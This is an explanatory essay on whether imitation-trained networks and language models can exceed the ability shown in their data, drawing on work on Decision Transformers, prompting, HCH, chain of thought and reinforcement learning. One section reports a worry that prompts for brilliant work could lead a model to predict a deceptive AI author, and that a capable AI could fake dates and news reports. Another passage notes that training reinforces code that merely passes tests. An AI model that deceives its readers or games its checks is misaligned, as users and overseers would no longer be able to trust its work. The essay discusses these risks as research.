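When Karvonen raised a chess network's estimate of the players' skill, he mostly restored ability that the network already had. janus thought that a request could take a model beyond anyone in its data, and offered the Decision Transformer, a network whose user tells it what score to achieve, as a counterexample to the ceiling claim. janus wrote that it had matched the best methods of its kind after training on random behavior, but this merges two sets of results, and only the smaller set came from training on random behavior.

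### Asking for a score

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes networks trained on records of video games, simulated robots and simple puzzles. For each step, a record contains the situation, the action and the score still to come, meaning the sum of all later rewards. The network learns to predict the action from everything before it, including that score. This is still imitation, but the network can learn how play that ends well differs from play that ends badly. To use the network, someone enters the score they want. After each action, a program subtracts the reward just earned, leaving the score still needed.

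The simplest example is finding the shortest path through 20 points joined by one-way links. The training data consisted of 1,000 random walks of ten steps each. Every step spent away from the goal cost one point, so a score of −3 meant that the goal was three steps away. The network predicted the remaining distance as well as the next move, and Chen and colleagues multiplied its probability for each distance *k* by

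(11 − *k*)¹⁰,

which strongly favors short paths. A three-step path gains a factor of (8/5)¹⁰, or about 110, over a six-step one. If the network considers the short path one-fiftieth as likely as the long one, the adjustment makes it about twice as likely. A path to which the network gives no chance at all stays at zero.

The resulting paths were nearly as short as possible. Many were stretches of a single walk in the data, but 15.8% were new, which means the network had joined pieces of different walks.

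In another test, the player had to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room and then reach a door in the third. Players who moved at random succeeded 3.1% of the time. A network that learned from 10,000 random games and was then asked for success reached the door 94.6% of the time, while a network trained to imitate only the successful games did so 95.1% of the time. Asking for success had much the same effect as deleting the failures from the data, in that the network succeeded far more often but its successes were no better than those it had learned from.

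The results that matched the best existing methods came from other data, recorded from agents that were still learning or were already fairly good. On the robot tasks, imitating the best tenth of the data worked about as well as asking for a high score. Chen and colleagues did report that the network could sometimes exceed its data, extrapolating in the video game Seaquest when asked for a higher score than any in the data. Its play was still poor, averaging 2.5 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100.

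### When a high request works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when a network of this kind will deliver the score that its user requests. They assume that the network has learned the data perfectly and that the target falls by exactly the reward earned at each step. Then

requested score − average score achieved ≤ *ε* × (1/*α* + 2) × *H*².

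*H* is the number of steps, each worth at most one point. *ε* is the largest chance, at any step, that an action doesn't have its usual result. *α* is the share of recorded runs that reached the requested score from the same starting point. If actions always have the same result, *ε* is zero and the network reaches the requested score, provided that some runs in the data did.

A small amount of randomness can ruin this guarantee. In a ten-step task where 1% of runs reached the requested score, the network falls short by at most about one point out of ten if actions misfire once in 10,000 steps. If they misfire once in 1,000 steps, the formula allows a shortfall of 10.2 points, which is more than the whole score and so guarantees nothing.

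A record of success doesn't distinguish skill from luck. Suppose half the people in the data accept 99 cents, while the other half take a gamble that pays a dollar 1% of the time and otherwise nothing. A model asked to earn a dollar will gamble, because only gamblers earned one, and it will make one cent on average.

Asking for 99 cents would solve that problem, but in some cases no request works. Suppose 99% of people use a method that succeeds 1% of the time, and 1% use a method that succeeds 99% of the time. Each method then accounts for half of all successes. A model that imitates successful people will choose the bad method half the time, so it will succeed only 50% of the time.

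The data must also contain enough good runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task in which only very high targets favor the right first move. The number of recorded runs needed to learn this grows as 10 to the power *H*/2, where *H* is the number of steps, so a 20-step task needs ten billion. In one of their experiments, a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, and the data came from random walks. Walks that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than at the goal, so good scores were extremely rare. Neither of the score-based networks learned to finish with a positive score.

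These networks also generally cannot join parts of different runs. For example, if travellers from the north always take the wrong road at a crossroads, and travellers from the east take the road home from the same crossroads, anyone who reads both sets of diaries can see how a northern traveller could get home. But a model asked for a northern traveller who gets home has no examples to follow. A model that used only the present location could succeed if its user waited until the crossroads to ask for home. Waiting would not help the Decision Transformer, because it uses the whole journey and no traveller from the north took the road home in the data.

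Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a simulated version of this problem, with a wall that limited the routes to the goal. The Decision Transformer failed completely, even in the easier of two versions. A simpler network that used only the current situation as input did well in the easier version but failed in the harder one, where many recorded runs went in a different direction.

In Chen and colleagues' example, the Decision Transformer joined pieces of random walks because it generated a new, ambitious target at every point instead of keeping one set at the start. The walks also went in all directions, so the data did not consistently pair one starting point with one mistake.

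Dynamic programming, an older family of methods, avoids the problem by working backwards. It first learns that one road from the crossroads leads home, which makes the crossroads valuable, and then that the road from the north leads to the crossroads. It can find a good route even if the data contain no good journeys, though versions that use neural networks are often unstable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that score-based imitation is "fundamentally limited" by the best runs in its data. Later work tries to remove this limit by adding components, such as the learned model of the environment in *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers several of these variants and still calls difficulty joining runs the central limitation of the basic method.

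The formula gives no guarantee for a score that nobody in the data reached, because *α* is then zero, so the result depends on how the network extrapolates. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested this with a simulated walking robot. When most of the recorded runs were poor, the simpler network's performance fell sharply once the target passed a point near the best recorded score. The Decision Transformer's performance stayed level, apparently because it ignored impossible targets. Its performance also fell when the researchers merged the target with the description of the situation so that the network could no longer ignore the target.

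They then trained the simpler network to respond to impossible targets by imitating the best recorded runs. This made such targets much less harmful, but the network still did not meet them.

### From scores to text

Ordinary text has no score attached, but it contains many signs of quality, such as the name of a journal, a prize or a colleague's praise. A prompt that includes such signs works somewhat like a requested score and can cause similar problems.

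For example, a user might ask for a column by a forecaster who has correctly predicted ten elections in a row. If 1,000 columnists had guessed by tossing coins, about one would have such a record. Unless skilled forecasters with that record outnumber lucky ones, the model will often produce a prediction like that of someone who was only lucky. It would be safer to ask for signs of a good method as well as a good record.

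Language models have one advantage over these small networks, which is that they learn from a huge variety of text and can combine some of what different authors know, as Abreu and colleagues showed with their two-hop questions. The failures on robots and mazes therefore do not prove that a language model must fail when asked for exceptional ability, but janus's counterexample does not show that it will succeed. Sutskever's hope that a network could work out what a person of great insight would do depends on extrapolation. In these experiments, networks given requests beyond their data sometimes did better than the data, sometimes ignored the request and sometimes got worse.

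### Who would have written this page?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as an observation that a page with these words exists. A good predictor's output then depends on what kind of world and what kind of author probably produced the page. Pages that show the ability a prompt calls for become rarer as that ability increases, so other explanations for the prompt's words matter more.

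Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", alignment being the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model began, "Unfortunately, there is no single solution", as a real article with that title might. When they presented the page as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote that the report "presents a full solution", then listed what it would cover without giving the solution. They point out that the prompt had produced a page that claimed to solve the problem, and that they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

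Researchers in 2050 should know more than researchers today, but a model given a page dated 2050 may predict what someone today would write under that date, because it has never processed a page from the future. GPT-3.5 tended to write from the standpoint of the present even when told not to. A related model often labeled newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022 but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The evidence is weak because the model's labels were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100.

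Commenters on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* discussed a model trained only on science papers up to 2010 and then given a title and date from 2020. One expected it to write fiction that someone could have written in 2010, and noted that earlier papers don't determine the properties of a bacterium nobody has discovered. Another replied that some discoveries can be worked out in advance. Darwin, for example, examined an orchid with an unusually deep flower and correctly inferred that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist. A model could make such inferences only if the prompt led it to predict a real paper from 2020.

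Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling all training text with its true date and source, so that users can ask for a page from a particular site in a particular year. They also suggest training on text in the order people wrote it, so that the network always predicts later text from earlier text. Without such measures, a model might have superhuman ability that no prompt about the present brings out, because nobody in the present could plausibly have written a page that shows it.

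### A proof of an unsolved problem

Suppose a user gives a model a page presented as a correct proof of a famous unsolved problem. Before considering any evidence that the proof is correct, the model might assign a 0.01% probability to a human having written a correct proof, 0.1% to an advanced AI having written one, and the remaining 99.89% to flawed proofs, hoaxes and fiction. These numbers are only illustrative.

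The user now adds evidence of correctness, such as reports from several expert referees. Suppose that a correct proof would certainly have such reports, while only one flawed or fictional page in a thousand would. Multiplying each prior probability by the chance of the evidence gives

- human: 0.01% × 1 = 0.01%
- AI: 0.1% × 1 = 0.1%
- flawed or fictional: 99.89% × 0.001 ≈ 0.1%.

Dividing each by their total, about 0.21%, gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the probabilities after the user adds a second, independent and equally strong piece of evidence.

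| Who or what produced the page | Before the evidence | After one piece of evidence | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human with a correct proof | 0.01% | 5% | 9% |
| An advanced AI with a correct proof | 0.1% | 48% | 91% |
| Someone with a flawed or fictional proof | 99.89% | 48% | 0.1% |

The evidence almost eliminates the flawed pages, but the AI remains ten times as likely as the human because a correct proof is equally good evidence for both. Evidence of quality cannot change that ratio, so a user who wants a human author needs evidence about the author.

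Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. As AI improves, a model prompted for outstanding work in other subjects should increasingly predict that an AI produced it.

The model may also infer an AI author from its own writing. A model from the same GPT-3.5 family wrote a bland essay on the future of AI and ended it with "This article was written by an AI writer." This was one sample, and post-training might have made the model more likely to call itself an AI.

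Predicting an AI author can let a network show more of its ability in what it writes, though it does not make the network more capable. A network that was better at mathematics than any person would have to predict human failures when continuing a human's work, but would not necessarily have to predict those failures when continuing an AI author's work.

Hubinger and colleagues mainly worry that a request for a brilliant paper could produce the model's best guess at what a deceptive AI would write, if advanced AIs in the predicted world might deceive people. This could happen even if the training data contains no such AI, as long as it has enough information to make one seem possible. The network would not have to be superhuman either. They compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do. The researcher's advice would be unsafe even though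 the researcher has only human ability.

One remedy is to make AI authors less likely. In the proof example, suppose the page is dated 1990 and this makes an AI author 10,000 times less likely. With both pieces of evidence that the proof is correct, the probability of a human author rises to about 99%. But a model that has learned that the problem was still unsolved after 1990 might treat the whole page as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues also consider prompts that describe a disaster at computer chip factories, or even a nuclear war, after which researchers continue without powerful AI. They think all such prompts have a limit, because a sufficiently capable AI could fake any date or news report. No evidence on the page can therefore make an AI author less likely than the model's estimated probability that such an AI already exists and would do this.

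Hubinger and colleagues therefore also recommend asking for less. A user could try increasingly ambitious prompts, measure the results and stop when they no longer improve, since going further would add risk without adding ability. They hope careful prompting could safely bring out anything a conceivable person or group of people could do. They think a request for more than that practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI.

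### Geniuses in fiction

A user could instead describe the character directly, as a genius or a superintelligence. But most texts with such characters are stories written by ordinary people.

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a forum post about how language models play characters, gives the example of Jane, who has an IQ of 9000 and a computer of unlimited power. Praising a character improves the model's answers only if characters who receive that praise in the training data tend to give better answers. Suppose characters described as smart answer correctly 90% of the time in factual writing and 60% of the time in fiction. If the word "smart" leaves both kinds of text equally likely, the model should answer correctly 75% of the time. An IQ of 9000 occurs almost only in fiction, so Jane should be right about 60% of the time, less often than a character who is just called smart.

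According to the post, adding that the story is completely true does not help much, because a storyteller could write that sentence too. This is a theoretical argument, and the post does not measure how much praising the character reduces accuracy. The argument applies most clearly to base models, since post-training can teach a model to treat a description as an instruction.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a human with artificially increased intelligence, and his editor, John Campbell, replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives Yudkowsky's version of the lesson, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Similarly, anyone who could predict exactly where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would move could play equally good chess by making those moves.

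Authors can get around this law to some extent, and their methods differ in how much real ability they put on the page.

Extra time helps writers the most. Larry Niven, another science fiction writer, observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of the working writers' podcast Writing Excuses, suggests an exercise in which a writer solves a character's problem immediately, then spends a week looking for better solutions. If the character gives the best one at once, the answer reflects a week of thought. A network that learns to predict such answers must learn something about finding good solutions, though those answers are no better than a person could find in a week.

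Hindsight can make a character seem more capable than it is. An author who already knows the solution can plant the tools and clues the character will need, and can choose only puzzles the character can solve. The character's reasoning may still be sound, but the author has removed much of what makes real problems hard, such as deciding which facts matter and whether the problem has a solution at all.

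An author can decide that a character's brilliant-sounding plan works, but this doesn't give the author any ability to solve real problems. Many plans that sound brilliant fail in reality. A network that learns from thrillers may learn how a mastermind's plan sounds and that such plans usually succeed in thrillers, which would make it overconfident about the real world.

A language model that is better at chemistry than a novelist could give a fictional chemist a synthesis that works. But if it is predicting what a novelist would write, it should produce something that only sounds like chemistry. To get a working synthesis, the user needs a prompt that makes correct chemistry the likely continuation, such as one written as a laboratory manual. A character can have the ability it is described as having only if the network has that ability and the prompt makes its use likely.

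### Text by and about capable AI

The ability shown in training data also rises as AI systems write more of the text. Hubinger and colleagues expected later collections of training text to contain more AI writing because more AIs would be publishing online. Some of it appears where readers might not expect it, such as in newspapers. Gwern's online *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* lists a 2025 study by Russell and colleagues titled *AI Use in American Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven, and Rarely Disclosed*.

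If an AI writes a proof that no person could have found, and someone posts it, a later model can learn to produce work at that level by ordinary imitation, just as a chess network can learn from games between programs. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' formula, *α* is no longer zero for that level of performance. The ceiling claim could still be true of the new model, but the ceiling would now be above human ability.

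News reports and reviews of what AI systems have done make it more plausible that an AI produced an impressive page, even though they only describe that ability and don't demonstrate it. If such reports raised the prior probability of an AI author in the proof example from 0.1% to 1%, a single piece of evidence would bring the probability of an AI author to 90%, a flawed page to 9% and a human author to 1%. The model would then be much less likely to respond to the request with a failed proof.

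More AI writing in the training data does not always improve a model's output, because much of it is routine. A model that learns to associate AI authors with bland essays may write bland essays when it predicts an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing AI writing from the data to stop models from predicting AI authors. They doubt that this would work reliably, since even a little AI text left in would show the model that such authors occur in its data. Removing AI writing would also remove any superhuman demonstrations it contains.

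Imitating earlier AIs passes their ability on to new models, but it does not explain how the first AIs to exceed people became that capable. Their additional ability had to come from another source, such as longer reasoning or training on a model's own attempts.

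## Whether many human-sized steps add up to more than human reasoning

A character might outdo every person even if none of its individual thoughts is beyond human ability. Suppose a proof would take a good mathematician 200 years, although no single line of it is especially hard. No mathematician would live long enough to finish it. A character that reasons equally well but does an hour's work in a minute would finish in about nine months, assuming the mathematician works 2,000 hours a year and the character runs continuously. If the work splits into separate parts, many copies could finish sooner.

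Even if no single step exceeds the reasoning depicted in its training data, a simulated character could exceed that reasoning by combining many steps. This works only if errors don't accumulate faster than progress and the character can use what it worked out earlier.

janus thought that predictors were well suited to long processes, because the sampling loop can run indefinitely, and that tests asking for one short answer miss this. janus also doubted that the best way to solve a hard problem was to ask for a finished article from the future, because articles don't present ideas in the order in which anyone finds them. It should work better to prompt for a process of inquiry, such as a researcher's notebook. If the character commits to an answer too early, the rest of the notebook may only rationalise it.

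### A tree of simulated people

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes a hypothetical man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he could use it. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody ever answers it. A commenter describes a strategy that does work. Hugh sees that he could prove a mathematical conjecture if he had three smaller results, so he asks a copy of himself for each one. Those copies divide their questions further, until some receive questions they can answer alone. The copies then pass their answers back up to Hugh.

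Another commenter asked what a tree of ten levels could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of thought, and could finish in about ten days if everyone sent out their questions at once. Christiano guessed that, with the right person and a way to include pointers in the messages, it could go roughly from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Adding more people at the bottom doesn't solve this problem, because the person at the top still has to understand the answers.

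Ought, a research organisation, tried something similar with real people. Each person worked on a programming puzzle for about five minutes, then left notes in a shared document for the next person. According to a second-hand account from one participant, people spent their time catching up and repeated each other's work, until eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in five minutes. The experiment used a small relay of people rather than a large tree, and a defender of the idea had never expected a few people to succeed without extra tools. But the result suggests that dividing a problem well can be as hard as solving it.

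A large tree also gives bad ideas many chances to spread. If one copy returns a persuasive but false message, the copy above may pass it on, and the messages that reach the top will be the ones people find hardest to resist. This can happen even if every copy in the tree is honest.

Christiano also defines a version for a real predictor, in which the system answers by predicting what a person would say after consulting the same system. He thinks this version clearly can't be more capable than the predictor, and suspects it would be less capable. If the predictor writes out the consultation instead of predicting only the person's final answer, later predictions can build on earlier ones.

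### What writing adds to a fixed network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If Yudkowsky's estimate of 200 successive steps for GPT-4 is right, the network has to answer a question within 200 steps unless it can write something first. Each token it writes re-enters at the bottom layer, so 1,000 tokens of written reasoning, called a chain of thought, would allow about 200,000 successive steps.

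A ball is hidden under one of five cups, which are then swapped according to a long list. Someone who writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to take one easy step at a time. A network that must give the final position immediately has to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers.

Computer scientists have worked out how much writing out intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can solve. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) counts a transformer as solving a yes-or-no problem in *r*(*n*) steps if, for every input of length *n*, the last of *r*(*n*) generated tokens is the right answer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when each unit can take a majority vote of its inputs.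 Most computer scientists believe that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain depends on how much the model writes. The table combines their results with those in the 2026 overview.

| Tokens written before answering an input of length *n* | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, according to nearly all known results |
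| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory, a class fairly close to TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Every problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups, and some harder ones |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in a time that is also a fixed power of *n* |
| No limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

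In the proofs, the transformer imitates a simple computer and uses the tokens it writes to record the computer's state and memory. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) states that the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of computer steps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result that writing tokens lets a network with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise require more layers as the problems got longer.

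These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, not that training will find them. The failures at multiplication in Bai and colleagues' experiments illustrate the difference. The theorems remove one reason for thinking that a network of fixed depth must be inferior to people, but they don't show that transformers are superior, since a patient person with enough paper can also carry out any computation.

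### How mistakes accumulate

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A character that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its attempts, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed in 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the longest task that the character completes with probability *s* has about

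*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

steps. For an even chance of success, *H* is 69 steps when *p* is 99%, 693 when it is 99.9% and 6,931 when it is 99.99%. The last improvement would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. So a character that is only slightly more careful than a person could carry out far longer chains of reasoning.

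The picture is worse if one mistake makes others more likely. Ross and Bagnell proved the classical result on this in 2010. Suppose an imitator departs from the expert's choice with probability *ε* in the situations that the expert encounters, and each bad step costs at most one point. Over *T* steps,

extra cost ≤ *ε* × *T*².

The square appears because the imitator learned only from situations that the expert reached. Its first mistake may put it in an unfamiliar situation, where every later step may also go wrong. With *ε* at 0.1% and 100 steps, an average of 0.1 steps would go wrong if mistakes were isolated. If the first mistake makes every later step go wrong too, the average rises to about 5 steps, or about 19 in a 200-step task.

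Bad steps accumulate more slowly if the imitator can recover from mistakes. If it gets back on course within three steps of any mistake, 100 steps include at most about 0.3 bad ones on average, and doubling the number of steps only doubles that figure.

Checking each step helps in the same way. Suppose the character gets 99% of steps right, a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes without rejecting any correct steps, and the character redoes whatever the checker rejects. About one accepted step in 1,000 is then wrong, so the character completes the 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. This assumes that the checker misses mistakes at random, but a character that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. A program that tests code or verifies a formal proof avoids this problem.

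### Experiments on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues wanted to separate carrying out a plan from making one. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or decisions.

Nearly all the models in the first experiment got the first turn right almost every time. But when they didn't write out their reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had its chance of having made no mistakes fall below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

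Accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The model made more mistakes when the history contained more of them. Even some very large models that were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history became less accurate after a faulty one. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result and resembles the behavior of Karvonen's chess network, which played worse after random opening moves.

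The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may make a model aim for success rather than a likely continuation. The models also began each turn without their earlier reasoning, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing old turns from the text helped ordinary models too, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

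Another test measured the longest list of words, given all at once, that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered directly could add up no more than six words.

| Model, reasoning in writing | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied mistakes, if all steps are equally reliable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
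| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Reasoning for longer helped the models much more than taking a majority vote over several attempts, which only slightly lengthened the lists they could add up. These were the leading models of 2025, and newer ones complete much longer real tasks. Addition is unusually easy to divide, since a model can add up parts of the list in any order. The experiment shows that accumulating errors don't necessarily stop a model after a few dozen steps, but it doesn't test whether a model can keep choosing the right steps.

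### Learning that changes the learner

Some problems may require a reasoner to learn new ways of thinking before it can take the next useful step. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that "you can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn". Continual learning means improving throughout one's existence, as people do.

Byrnes means something more demanding than remembering new facts. His examples include a person over a 20-year career and AlphaZero, a program that became an expert at board games by playing against itself. Both permanently change the connections that produce their behavior, and both discover things nobody showed them. Each new skill becomes a basis for others. Byrnes says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the expert she could become by 35.

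He then imagines a transformer that learns to predict another program's moves in the video game Breakout. The other program starts with random play and improves over a million steps by adjusting its own weights. After training, the transformer's weights are frozen, and it generates move after move as a base model generates text. He asks whether its play would keep improving beyond the play it was trained on, as the original program's would.

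Byrnes thinks an ideal imitator could do this. With unlimited computing power, it could consider every possible program as an explanation of the record and find the one that was doing the learning. Training a transformer can only find the weights that best predict the record. The transformer would then have to use temporary internal numbers to reproduce what the learning program does by changing its own weights millions of times. Byrnes doesn't believe a practical network can contain a whole second learning system like that. In his view, the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to run the learning algorithm itself, and then the improvement no longer comes from imitation.

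Byrnes says that written reasoning doesn't change the argument, and uses another thought experiment to explain why. In it, developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices, from a model's training data, then give the trained model a textbook on the subject. To understand eigenvectors, a later topic, the model first has to understand matrices and how to multiply them. But its weights don't change as it reads, so on each pass it has to make sense of the textbook again within a fixed number of layers. Any notes it writes are more text that it has to process in the same way. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not solve tricky new problems or extend the subject, but nobody has run the experiment.

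Byrnes argues that a language model can't imitate the process of learning well enough to continue for years into a field that its training data don't contain. He accepts that it can imitate someone as they are today, and even the same person after a month of studying a new subject, if the training data cover that subject. He also grants that future models might match what a group of brilliant people could do in a minute, because a minute is too short for people to learn much. He does not conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. In the discussion that followed, he extended his claim about imitating learning to networks that learn how to learn through reinforcement learning, if their weights are then frozen.

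### Long context, notes and retraining

In the most detailed reply, a commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but thought that later ones might pass by using their context, the text that a model can process at one time. A model could work out an idea in its higher layers and write an explanation suited to its lower layers, which would then process the idea quickly on later passes. It could write many explanations and keep those that worked. The internal numbers stored for earlier tokens would then serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answered that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass.

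The theorems about written reasoning support the commenter's view in principle, since a transformer that can write without limit can imitate any computer, including one running a learning algorithm. But the imitation could take an enormous number of tokens. If a learner has a billion weights and the model writes one token per weight at every update, a million updates take a quadrillion tokens. The commenter's proposal needs a much shorter explanation that captures the useful result of learning without reproducing every change.

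Experiments have not settled whether a network can learn how to learn by imitating a learner. Several teams have trained transformers on records of other programs learning to play games, and some report that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes objects that a student may have just copied the good strategies that its teacher eventually found. He proposes ending the record while the teacher is still improving and checking whether the student improves beyond that point. A commenter offered one paper's graph as an example of such improvement, then conceded that he had misread it. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network on 50 steps of a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, and reported that the network kept learning until step 100. That program only needs to track a few counts and averages, so imitating it is much easier than imitating someone mastering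 a science.

Notes in an outside database expand the model's memory but raise the same difficulty. Byrnes compares the model to a man from 30,000 BC who has a database about lasers and can't understand any entry in it. His critics reply that good notes explain how ideas are connected, as textbooks do, and that a language model already understands far more than this man. Both replies are reasonable, but they are strongest when the new ideas are close to ones the model knows.

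Retraining avoids the difficulty by changing the weights. Developers can have a model study new material and write out what follows from it, then train the model on the results. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a survey of the field, reports that large pretrained networks lose much less of their earlier knowledge during such training than researchers once feared. According to the survey, models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which mastering one subject makes the next easier. It suggests that notes, retrieval and retraining might together be enough, but leaves open whether something more fundamental has to change. It also notes that models have reached new insights although they learn new fields less efficiently than a mathematician does.

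Byrnes would count a system that keeps retraining itself as a real continual learner, so his argument about frozen networks doesn't rule it out. He does doubt that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, but that is a separate prediction that his argument does little to support.

### Which tasks each argument covers

Many human-sized steps are most likely to add up to more than human reasoning when the model has already learned the necessary concepts and its work can be checked reliably. Examples include searching for a formal proof, testing a large program and comparing thousands of papers. A character can exceed any person at such tasks by working quickly and patiently, even if an expert could have thought of each step.

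Byrnes's case is strongest for work that builds one unfamiliar concept on another for years. Instead of learning a new concept, a model could in principle replace it with its definition each time it occurs. But if every concept uses the previous one twice, the tenth expands into 1,024 copies of the starting idea and the twentieth into more than a million. Someone who has mastered the intermediate concepts can use the twentieth without expanding it.

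Much research lies between these extremes. A project may need only two or three new ideas, each of which can be explained in familiar terms in a page of notes. A frozen model with a long context could plausibly complete such a project. If developers then train the next model on the results, its predictor learns those ideas, and its characters can start from them.

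## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws it out

In reinforcement learning, developers give a model tasks, score its attempts and change its weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Some researchers think this teaches the model ways of reasoning that it didn't learn in pretraining. Others think it mostly makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

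### Training on success

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of reinforcement learning that developers use for tasks with checkable answers. A training program gives the model a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a coding task with tests to pass. The model writes several attempts by ordinary sampling, each with its own chain of thought. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

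Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. A common method called GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, which here is 0.25. Before some rescaling, each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The method doesn't separate useful steps from useless ones within a successful attempt, so it also strengthens any nonsense that preceded a right answer. But useful steps appear in successes more often than in failures, so over thousands of problems, training strengthens them more than the nonsense.

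The ceiling claim depends on imitation training, which rewards a network for matching its data. In the chess position where 70% of players find the good move, the best imitator plays it 70% of the time. If the network instead earns 1 for the good move and 0 for the blunder, its expected reward equals the probability that it plays the good move, so it does best by playing that move every time. There might also be a better move that nobody in the data has played. Imitation would push its probability towards zero, whereas a checker that gave it a higher reward would make it more probable once the network had tried it.

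The checker can be much less capable than the model. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8051 is 83 × 97, so a program that only multiplies could train a network to factor. The programming language Lean similarly checks every step of a formal mathematical proof, whether or not any person could have found the proof.

This removes the ceiling only to the extent that the checker is accurate. A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong, and training then reinforces whatever got it past the tests. For a political strategy or a theory of history there is usually no checker, so developers rely on ratings by people or other models. If the raters can't tell a brilliant plan from a plausible bad one, training won't favor the brilliant one.

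### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Go gives the clearest example of a system surpassing the human players it learned from. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind built AlphaGo in two stages. A network first learned to predict the moves in 30 million positions from games by strong human players, and got 57% of them right. It then improved by playing against versions of itself, and went on to win more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people. The full program also used search, trying out possible continuations before each move. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

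AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It was given only the rules and started from random play, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). Before each move, it used its neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. The network was then trained to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win. It was partly imitating a player slightly better than itself, because the search corrected some of its mistakes. As the network improved, so did the search, and therefore the player it imitated. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

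DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did but lost to AlphaGo Zero, so in this case predicting human moves more accurately did not mean playing better.

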